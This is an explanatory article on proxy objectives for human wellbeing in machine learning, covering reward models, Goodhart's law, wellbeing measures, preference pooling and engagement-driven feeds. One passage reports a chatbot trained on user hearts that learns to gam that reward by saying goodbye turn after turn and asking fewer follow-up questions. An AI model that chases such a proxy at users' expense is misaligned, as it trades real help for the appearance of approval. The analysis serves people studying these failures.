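# Proxy objectives for human wellbeing and preference in machine learning

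## What a proxy objective is and how a system learns one

In machine learning, a proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers train a system to increase because they cannot, during training, measure what they actually want. Systems that advise, teach, treat or entertain people nearly always need one. Engineers have no direct measure of a person's wellbeing after each conversation, or of how well the system satisfied preferences the person would stand by on reflection. They train on clicks, star ratings and return visits instead, and hope that this also improves wellbeing.

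A company might run a chatbot that gives advice on money, work and family quarrels, and ask users to rate each chat from one to five stars. The company's target is for users to be better off because of the advice. The stars are the signal, the raw data that people supply. The company uses past chats to fit a model that predicts how many stars a new reply would get, then trains the chatbot to write replies with higher predicted ratings. The predicted rating is the proxy objective, or proxy for short. The company could also telephone a random sample of users three months later and ask whether they have paid down their debt or made up with their brother. Their answers could serve as an outside measure, which is a measurement of the target that does not use the signal being optimised.

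The example is invented, but real systems closely resemble it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a model that predicted the scores users of Amazon's Alexa gave to conversations, using 4,340 dialogues and 23 features such as the length of the user's last utterance and signs of confusion. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) did something similar for the Chai chatbot app with 50 million partial conversations, using data that included star ratings and the number of messages a user went on to send. The same substitution occurs outside chat. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026), a survey of personalised image generation, points out that the algorithms never process a user's intent, only a stand-in built from interaction signals.

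### The training loop

Developers begin by collecting signals. Some pay people to compare outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine replies to each prompt from best to worst. Other developers record what users already do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand.

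The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that predicts how people would rate an output it has not seen rated. For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Engineers usually work with the score $r_i = \log p_i$, which makes the probability depend only on the gap between the two scores:

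$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two replies have equal scores, judges split evenly. A gap of one point means that they pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. To train the model, engineers take each prompt $x$ with its chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$ and adjust the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

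$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

which pulls the two scores apart in the direction the judge chose.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero. A reply can score well because the alternatives were worse, and the comparison data don't show whether any of the replies benefited the reader.

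The formula also assumes that each reply has a single score that holds for every judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as a modelling assumption, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well. Judges disagree quite a lot, however. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models matched the preferences of those four groups 72% of the time and those of the remaining group 70% of the time. This is respectable accuracy, but only for a particular set of people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

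A heart is not a comparison, since the user sees one reply and reacts or does not. Here the reward model is a binary classifier. Let $s = 1$ if the reply received a heart and $0$ if it did not, and let $p_\theta(x,y)$ be the predicted probability of a heart. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\big[\, s \log p_\theta(x,y) + (1-s)\log(1 - p_\theta(x,y)) \,\big].$$

Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues oversampled them until they made up a tenth of a million training examples. (Star ratings can go into an ordinary regression, as in the Alexa system.)

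Developers then use the score to change what users see. The simplest way is best-of-N sampling: the system drafts N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Chai did this and left the underlying chatbot untouched. The more thorough way is to update the chatbot itself, so that high-scoring replies become more likely in the first place. With reinforcement learning the quantity to be maximised is usually

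$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this stage of training and $\pi$ the chatbot now. Averaged over the replies of the current chatbot, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training has made a reply ten times likelier than it was, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the reply must earn 0.23 extra points of reward to pay for the shift.

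This KL penalty exists because the reward model learned from replies much like those of $\pi_0$, and its scores become less trustworthy as replies become less like them. A smaller $\beta$ permits more optimisation pressure, meaning stronger selection for a high score. The penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from $\pi_0$ but not in which direction, and no term in the formula refers to the target.

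The company then deploys the new version, and users' reactions to it become the next batch of data. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat this cycle indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current best model each time. In a deployed product, the people who supply the new ratings have already talked to earlier versions.

### The loop in a working product

Meta's experiment is unusually informative because it tested the trained chatbots on live users. Before training for hearts, Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version had received. They then trained three variants that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (zero, 0.1 and 0.3), kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and randomly assigned users to the variants.

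| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased, as the proxy's builders intended. Farewells also increased, because a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart in the training data. The variant with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained variants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the 16% drop is a conflict between two proxies and only indirect evidence of worse help.

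The experiment had no measure from outside the product. The team justified using hearts as a signal by their link with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But retention is also a measure of product use. Someone who returns every day may be thriving on the product or may be stuck, and neither hearts nor visits are enough to distinguish the two.

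Developers no longer train models on human ratings alone. Lambert describes learning from human preferences as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Developers also train on synthetic data written from a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic has its model Claude use such a document, which it calls a constitution, to generate example conversations and rank possible responses. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues judge that human feedback still plays a central role, and add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes a mixture of reward signals for ChatGPT, to which one update added users'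 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A written specification can include qualities that no user would reward in the moment, which is an advantage. But a model's ranking of replies against that specification is also a measurable proxy for the target, so someone still has to check that people end up better off.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording comes from Marilyn Strathern, whom *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits with generalising the point: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. (Strathern's "target" is the number that people push on, so the proxy, and not the goal behind it.)

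Goodhart's law is a slogan that covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, using a goal $G$, a metric $M$ and a regulator who can see only $M$.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, selecting for high $M$ also selects for positive noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a reply that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1. Among the advice chats with five stars, some helped the user and others got five stars only because the user was in a good mood, so on average these chats helped less than their ratings suggest.

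Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Warmth may accompany good advice in ordinary chats, but a chatbot trained to be far warmer than any adviser may reassure a user about a debt that needs attention. This can happen because the reward model was fitted to too narrow a range of outputs, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

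Causal Goodhart occurs when a system raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, helpful chats tend to end with a friendly goodbye, but a chatbot that adds one unprompted gets the user's heart reaction without having helped.

The adversarial variant occurs only when other people have goals of their own. For example, counsellors whose pay depends on their clients' wellbeing scores could hand out the questionnaire only on days when their clients are doing well.

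These variants need different remedies. The KL penalty mainly guards against the extremal variant by keeping outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. It does little about noise in the ratings and does not address the counsellor example.

Goodhart's law is not exact in the way a law of physics is. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) trace proxy failure through neuroscience, economics and ecology, and stress that it is often only partial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the narrower and more defensible claim that a positive correlation between proxy and target does not establish that maximising one maximises the other, and that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will face. Meta's 0.95 came from models that nobody had trained for hearts. It was good evidence that the reward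 model could predict hearts, but it could not show how training for hearts would affect everything else.

### Amenable and structurally unsuited uses

A proxy can stand in for its target in some uses, called amenable domains. In these, raising the proxy as far as the developer intends to raise it also raises the target, and an outside measure can confirm this. The definition depends on the developer's intentions because a proxy that is harmless when optimized lightly may be ruinous when optimized heavily. A use does not qualify if the proxy happens to work but nobody could find out if it stopped working.

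A proxy is structurally unsuited to a use when it fails for reasons that more data or a more accurate reward model would not remove. One test is whether training would still go wrong with a reward model that predicted every user's reaction perfectly. Meta's repeated goodbyes would probably disappear, since few people would send a heart to one farewell after another. Refusals are harder to fix because users seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request, even when declining is right. Han and colleagues found that filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped. The reward model predicted users' reactions correctly, but those reactions favoured the wrong behaviour. Factual accuracy seems to be similar. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the hearts in its training data went to answers that users *perceived* as correct. If users cannot spot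 an error, a perfect predictor of their hearts will not penalise it.

An unavoidable error does not by itself make a proxy structurally unsuited to a use. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect occurs with any inexact metric, but in their simple model higher scores still go with better outcomes, though the gains are smaller than the scores suggest. A proxy with this kind of error is still usable. A proxy is unsuitable when further optimisation makes the target worse, or when no one can tell whether it does. A different signal may change that judgement. For example, asking users after three months could reveal bad advice that star ratings missed. Anyone who calls a use structurally unsuited should therefore list the signals they considered.

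### The questions for a reviewer

Anyone deciding whether to approve a system such as the advice chatbot needs answers to six questions. They come in this order because failing an early one can make the later answers worthless.

1. Can anyone measure the target apart from the signal? This requires a decision about what "better off" means, on which theories of wellbeing differ, and then a way to measure it that does not run through the stars.
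2. Does the signal reveal the target? A user may give five stars for relief, for politeness or for help, and only the last is what the company wanted.
3. What does the proxy omit? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose result *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) summarises, found conditions under which every proxy that misses a single attribute of human value leads to catastrophe.
4. How hard will the developer optimise the proxy? *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a flawed proxy can still improve on the status quo if the system's capabilities are constrained enough, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that strong selection can help, stall or do harm, depending on how the extreme values of the goal compare with those of the error.
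5. Can the system influence its judges? Users who have taken a chatbot's advice for a year may rate it by standards that the chatbot helped to form.
6. What do later outcomes show? The company can compare users of the old and new versions months afterwards, on the debt and the quarrel rather than on the stars.

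## Define the wellbeing or preference the proxy stands for

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, preference satisfaction and objective lists. The company with the advice chatbot would collect different data under each.

### Three theories and what each would measure

Hedonists hold that a life goes well insofar as it contains more pleasure than suffering, where pleasure includes any feeling that is good to have, such as quiet contentment. On this view, the company should find out how its users feel from hour to hour. A user's quarrel with his brother matters only insofar as it causes misery. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that would give people any pleasant experience they wanted. He argued that people would have reason to refuse a lifetime in it, because they care about more than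 how their lives feel.

Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. A company using this definition would ask users what they hoped for and check whether it happened. That could include things a user never experiences, such as a brother doing well after the two have lost touch. A mood diary would not record these. But people sometimes want things out of ignorance. Someone who wants a loan because she has misread the interest rate is no better off for getting it.

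Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, health and achievement. The company would measure each item and decide how much it counts. An obvious objection is that someone other than the user writes the list, and the user may reject it.

These theories often support the same conclusion in practice, since people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. They support different conclusions when, for example, a user asks whether to call her brother after two years of silence. The reply "You owe him nothing" may bring her an evening of relief and be exactly what she wanted to hear, but still lead her to lose her relationship with him.

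Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define wellbeing as longer-term functioning and life outcomes rather than momentary mood. They note that labour and hard exercise hurt at the time but can still add to a good life, and they decline to commit to one philosophical doctrine. That neutrality is reasonable for their argument that approval in the moment is a poor objective for life advice. But anyone writing a training objective eventually has to make specific tradeoffs, such as how much distress tonight is worth accepting for a mended family next summer.

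### Which preferences, and satisfaction with what

"What users want" is also ambiguous. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from what people do, and stated preferences are those people report. Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through, which is close to considered judgement. A user who opens the app at two every morning reveals a preference for chatting, but she may say she wants to cut down. If she learned how the habit affected her sleep, she might want to stop, or she might decide that the company was worth the lost sleep.

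Choices can mislead even when the chooser knows everything relevant. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the case of Norma, who has money to divide. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* supposes that she would most like a third party to hand her all of it. If someone offers her that arrangement as an option, however, she feels responsible for the outcome, so she turns it down and splits the money equally. An observer guided by her choices would conclude that an equal split is best for her. The act of choosing has changed what she is choosing between. (How far clicks and ratings reveal preferences in practice is the subject of the next check.)

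Satisfaction with a service also differs from satisfaction with life, and a five-star rating for a chat may reflect only the first. That is enough if the company meant only to improve the service. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and retrieval. A company that builds a summarising tool can make "users find the summary useful" its target and leave out wellbeing. But it would be wrong to claim that it had improved users' lives based on ratings of the service.

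### The instruments

The most common outside measure of wellbeing is a single question about how satisfied people are with their life as a whole, usually answered from 0 to 10. Longer questionnaires depend less on people understanding any one question. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so it suits someone who defines wellbeing as an objective list of goods. Anderson and colleagues recommend both for evaluating studies, alongside outcomes specific to the decision the user faced.

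Experience sampling is closer to what a hedonist wants to measure. An app prompts people at random moments and asks how they feel right then, which avoids relying on memory. The prompts are a nuisance, though, and people who keep answering may differ from those who give up.

All of these measures are noisy. The economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade questioned 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and reported in 2008 that their life-satisfaction answers correlated at only 0.59. A measure of feelings from a diary of the previous day was slightly more stable, at 0.64. Some of that instability is real change, but few people's lives change that much in two weeks. So one user's answer is weak evidence about that user, though averages over many users can still be informative. If answers on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the company needs about 250 users in each group to have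 an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two versions of the chatbot. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point, it needs about 6,300 per group.

Symptom scales are steadier and narrower. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks how often nine symptoms have bothered someone over the past two weeks and scores each from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. When Kurt Kroenke and his co-authors introduced it in 2001, patients' scores correlated at 0.84 with those from a telephone interview within 48 hours. Clinicians commonly treat a fall of five points as a meaningful improvement. The scale is therefore useful for a therapy chatbot with depressed users, but nearly useless for the advice chatbot, where many users will start too close to zero for their scores to fall that far. The company also can't learn from a low score whether a user still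 has problems with debts or a brother.

The timing of a measurement matters as much as the choice of scale. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people habituate, so short-term gains in wellbeing may not last. A survey a week after the advice could record a gain that disappears within months.

### Where choice and happiness part

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, the company could measure either choices or happiness and get the same answer. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether they do on 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. They wrote 13 scenarios with two options each. In one, the options were an $80,000 job that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a $140,000 job that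 allowed six. Most respondents predicted both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. Most of the disagreements were in the same direction, as these examples show. The Cornell figures exclude students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Scenario and sample | Same option for both | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
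|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, Denver | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, Cornell | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Apple or orange, Cornell | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Interesting path or practical career, Cornell | 62% | 35% | 3% |

In all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, respondents favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. In the fruit scenario, included as a check on the method, only enjoyment was at stake, and their choices and predictions nearly always matched.

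The students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. It alone accounted for 38% of the variation, the eleven other aspects for 21%, and all twelve together for 41%. Among the eleven, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status mattered most. In the career scenario, happiness accounted for only 24% of the variation, and the other aspects added another 13 percentage points.

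Only 7% of the students said that any of their mismatches was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. Some of the gap may come from asking the same person both questions, because it shrank from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points when different people answered each. The choices were also hypothetical, and people facing a real job offer might behave differently. Still, the pattern held across samples and survey designs. The company could probably use happiness and choice interchangeably for small matters, but career advice involves the kind of decision where Benjamin and colleagues found the two furthest apart. The wording of the question also matters. In Denver, answers about life satisfaction conflicted with choice in 11% of cases, and answers to the two happiness questions conflicted with it in 17%.

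### When the survey question becomes the objective

A measure that agrees with people's choices 83% of the time may still be a poor thing to maximise. The blog post *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law* explains why, using a passage cut from the final version of a paper on wellbeing as a goal of government. In it, Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and their co-author argue that if a single question gives the parts of wellbeing the wrong weights relative to people's own preferences, it will stop being a good proxy once a government adopts it as a policy target. With a limited budget, even a well-meaning government would end up looking for whatever raises life satisfaction relative to everything else people value. If the answers give too little weight to the future, for instance, the government may spend too little on education.

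A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the advice company has ten units of effort to divide between calming users down, $c$, and improving their prospects, $p$. Users care about both equally, but their survey answers give calm three times the weight. Let wellbeing $W$ and the survey score $S$ be

$$W = \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{p}, \qquad S = 3\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{p}.$$

While the company is still expanding both services, wellbeing $W$ and the survey score $S$ rise together, and the survey looks like an excellent proxy. Once the company is spending all ten units, an even split gives $W \approx 4.47$ and $S \approx 8.94$. Putting nine units into calm and one into prospects maximises the survey score at 10 but lowers wellbeing to 4.

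The error can be small, however. If the survey gave calm only 1.2 times the weight, maximising the survey answer would lower users' wellbeing by less than half of one per cent. So the argument does not rule out single questions as objectives, but anyone who uses one needs to estimate the weights. Benjamin and colleagues' results on money suggest that the life-satisfaction question underweights income. The drafters want governments to collect such data routinely. A survey answer remains a useful outside measure if nobody is optimising it and it is read alongside a record of what users owe.

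### Whether happiness scales support comparisons

A more basic objection is that average happiness scores may not be comparable. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) points out that surveys record happiness in ordered categories, such as "very", "pretty" and "not too happy", which don't show how far apart the levels are. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that people within one broad category may also differ in intensity in ways these studies cannot measure. To compare the averages of two groups, a researcher has to assume something about how the underlying happiness is distributed.

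The assumption can decide the result. Suppose that on one scale, users of the new chatbot have normally distributed happiness with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, while users of the old one have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new version has the higher average. If we replace every value $h$ with $e^h$, everyone keeps their place in the ranking and would tick the same box as before, but the averages become $e^{0.2+0.125} \approx 1.38$ for the new version and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ for the old one. The old version now has the higher average because it had more very happy users, and the second scale gives them more weight. Bond and Lang show that the standard statistical models can rank two groups only if their variances are exactly equal. They examined nine areas of happiness research and in all of them rejected the conditions for a ranking free of such assumptions. An earlier version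 of their paper found that even the answer to whether men have become happier relative to women depends on which of these two distributions one assumes.

People's numerical ratings of their feelings predict what they do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people in Germany, the UK and Australia over four decades. A single number for feelings predicted later behaviour better than a collection of socioeconomic variables did. People who gave low numbers were more likely to leave their neighbourhoods, partners and jobs, and to end up in hospital. Kaiser and Oswald report that these relationships were close to linear. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports, for example, that workers who rated their job satisfaction 6 out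 of 7 had a 10% probability of quitting.

This answers part of the objection. If each step down the scale raises the chance of leaving by a similar amount, people seem to use the numbers in an orderly way, and a scale that greatly stretches one end looks less natural. But the chance of leaving is not an amount of wellbeing, and a linear relationship between answers and departures does not show that one person's 7 feels like another's. Kaiser also told INET Oxford that the results may not apply to low- and middle-income countries. The company should report the share of users in each category as well as the average. Bond and Lang's criticism applies much less to a version that moves users up throughout the scale than to one that produces more tens and more zeros.

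### When users differ

So far the target has been one person's wellbeing, but a reward model pools the judgements of many people, and the result can be wrong even if every judgement is sincere and correct. Suppose the advice chatbot can answer a question about money with reply A, a general savings tip, or reply B, directions to a free debt-advice service. The table divides the users into three groups and shows how much each reply is worth to each group on a common scale. The last column gives the result of the Bradley–Terry formula for each group.

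| Users | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 45% | 7 | 6 | 73% |
| Managing | 35% | 6 | 5.5 | 62% |
| In serious debt | 20% | 1 | 9 | under 0.1% |
| All users | 100% | 5.45 | 6.43 | 55% |

Reply B does almost a point more good on average, but Reply A, the savings tip, wins 55% of the comparisons. A reward model trained only on the pooled results therefore scores Reply A 0.19 points higher, and training favours that reply. More comparisons would give the same 55%, and they still would not show how much the choice matters to people in debt, who can only say which reply they prefer.

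Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean whatever affects people's judgements but is not given to the reward model. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students, because most of its customers are well off. They prove that standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Under this rule, adding new replies can reverse the ranking of two existing ones even if nobody changes their mind about them. Suppose that everyone always picks the reply they prefer, and that A beats B in 80% of comparisons because only users in debt, who make up the other 20%, prefer B. The company then adds four more replies, which users in debt rank between B and A and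 everyone else ranks below both. If the company tests every pair equally often, A still wins 80% of its comparisons but B now wins 84%, so B ranks first.

Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches average utility if people's disagreements about each reply are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Differences in taste about two jokes may come close to meeting this requirement, but the debt example does not, because being in debt lowers the value of one reply and raises that of the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone.

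How bad can it get? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and use a parameter $\beta$ for how reliably choices follow them. With one comparison per user and no limit on how far the model may move, every method has a distortion of at least

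$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 5$, where someone with the strongest possible preference picks their favourite 99% of the time, the minimum distortion is about 2.5. This means that for some populations even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average. The distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is at least about twice the minimum for large $\beta$, and can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when a KL limit keeps the model near its starting point. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, matches the minimum for large $\beta$.

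These are worst cases, and real users may be far from them. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply to this work whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the practical size of the problem is still disputed. But the simple version of the failure doesn't require an unusual population. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (2025), 70% of users mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other, and standard training favors the majority's option however strong the minority's preference becomes.

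Data on how quickly people choose can help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses it to estimate the intensity of preferences, assuming that people decide faster when they care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a spread of scores for each reply instead of one number, which shows where hidden context affects preferences. When they mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, the replies explained 53% of the variation, compared with 89% and 77% for the separate sets. A low figure is a reason to look at groups separately. Nash learning does not remove that need, because its guarantee for the whole population does not extend to subgroups, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out.

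Average utility is only one possible target. It requires a common scale for different people's gains, which Bond and Lang question, and it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh many others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. A company may reasonably prefer to protect its worst-off users or set a minimum for every group, but it should choose its target before it sees the results.

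### Carrying out the check

The company should write down a theory of wellbeing, the people it has in mind and a time span, all specifically enough that the statement could turn out false. For the advice chatbot it might write: "People who ask about debt, including those who leave after one chat, will owe less and be more satisfied with their lives six months later than similar people who got the old version." With this prediction, the company would be using life satisfaction as the guide to wellbeing and counting lower debt as good for people in itself, like an item on an objective list. A hedonist would replace the life-satisfaction question with experience sampling.

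The company then needs two outside measures whose errors are unlikely to coincide. It could use the amount users owe, taken from credit records with their consent, and a life-satisfaction question asked by a separate survey team. Two questionnaires answered on the same afternoon would be a worse pair because a good mood raises both scores. The company should decide in advance how large a difference counts as an improvement and which measure takes priority if they conflict.

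The two measures agree if both improve or both worsen for the people and period named. If satisfaction rises while debts grow, the chatbot may have made users comfortable with a worsening position. If debts fall while satisfaction drops, users may have lost out in ways that credit records miss, perhaps by giving up things they valued. Either result fails the check until the company can explain it, and collecting more star ratings will not provide that explanation.

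The check also fails if the company cannot name a measure besides ratings and return visits, or if it defines "better off" after seeing which number went up. It also fails if average satisfaction rises only because financially comfortable users like the savings tips, while the people in debt, whom the company set out to help, owe more than before.

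## Check whether clicks, choices and ratings reveal what people want

A company that has decided what it wants more of still has to check whether its data are evidence of it. Social media feeds are the best-studied case. A recommender, the program that picks and orders the posts in a feed, learns mostly from engagement, which is what people click, like, share and linger on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Ranking this way treats behaviour as revealed preference, which means assuming that a user who keeps reading wants to read.

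In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill, or she may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model. The user has an impulsive side, system 1, which reacts to the post in front of her, and a forward-looking side, system 2, whose preferences they count as what she really wants. Four numbers describe a session:

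- $\bar v$, the value of the content: what system 2 gains on average from a post while it is still interested.
- $q$, the span: the probability, after each post, that system 2 still has a use for another one.
- $p$, the "moreishness": the probability that a post hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave.
- $W$, the value of whatever else she could do in the time one post takes.

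At first system 2 is getting something out of the session. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, and each is worth $\bar v - W$ after subtracting the time it costs. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when a post fails to hook system 1. That adds another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, each of which costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Her expected utility $S$ and the expected number of posts she reads $T$ are therefore

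$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

provided that $S$ is positive. If it is negative, system 2 foresees this and she doesn't open the app at all. The platform in the model sincerely wants to maximise $S$, but it can observe only $T$. So the model isolates the damage that a wrong theory of users does, apart from any damage done by the pursuit of advertising revenue.

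The table applies the formulas to some invented feeds, with $W = 1$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar v$ | Posts read, $T$ | Utility, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.857 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Padded out | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 11 | 2 |
| More valuable posts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If the platform switches on autoplay and $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, sessions grow from six posts to eight while the user's utility halves. If the platform instead finds posts on subjects she has more use for, sessions also grow from six posts to eight, but her utility rises by 50%. An A/B test, in which the platform randomly gives some users the new version, would show the same gain in engagement for both changes. In the last row, posts are 50% more valuable and her utility more than doubles, but sessions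 don't get longer, so a platform that measures only session length would see no reason to keep the change.

If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, the session reaches ten posts at $p = 5/6$, where utility is zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish than that, the user quits. This would explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

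### Which changes make engagement a bad guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a result about cases where the most engaging feed a platform could offer is worse for the user than the best one and also keeps her longer. In these cases, the most engaging feed must either be more moreish than the best feed, or have a longer span with less valuable posts. The padded feed in the table is an example of the second, since it uses a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

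Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if $p$ never exceeds 0.05, value always stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed has a span of 0.8, the user loses at most about 0.6 out of a utility of about 5. They call this kind of content "salad", as opposed to "junk food".

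Most feeds probably contain some of each, since a post that tempts system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 2 + p$, while the span stays at 0.8. As $p$ increases from 0, engagement and utility first rise together. Utility peaks at 6.5 when $p$ is about 0.55 and the session is just over six posts long. Engagement keeps rising, and when $p$ reaches about 0.9, the user reads more than fourteen posts and gets no net benefit from them. A platform that compared engagement with satisfaction during the early changes would have seen both rise.

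The model simplifies by assuming that each post is an independent draw from the same distribution, that the user knows roughly what a visit is worth to her, and that her habits don't change between visits. It also assumes that system 2 is right about what she wants, which no record of her scrolling could establish.

### Behaviour is compatible with any preference

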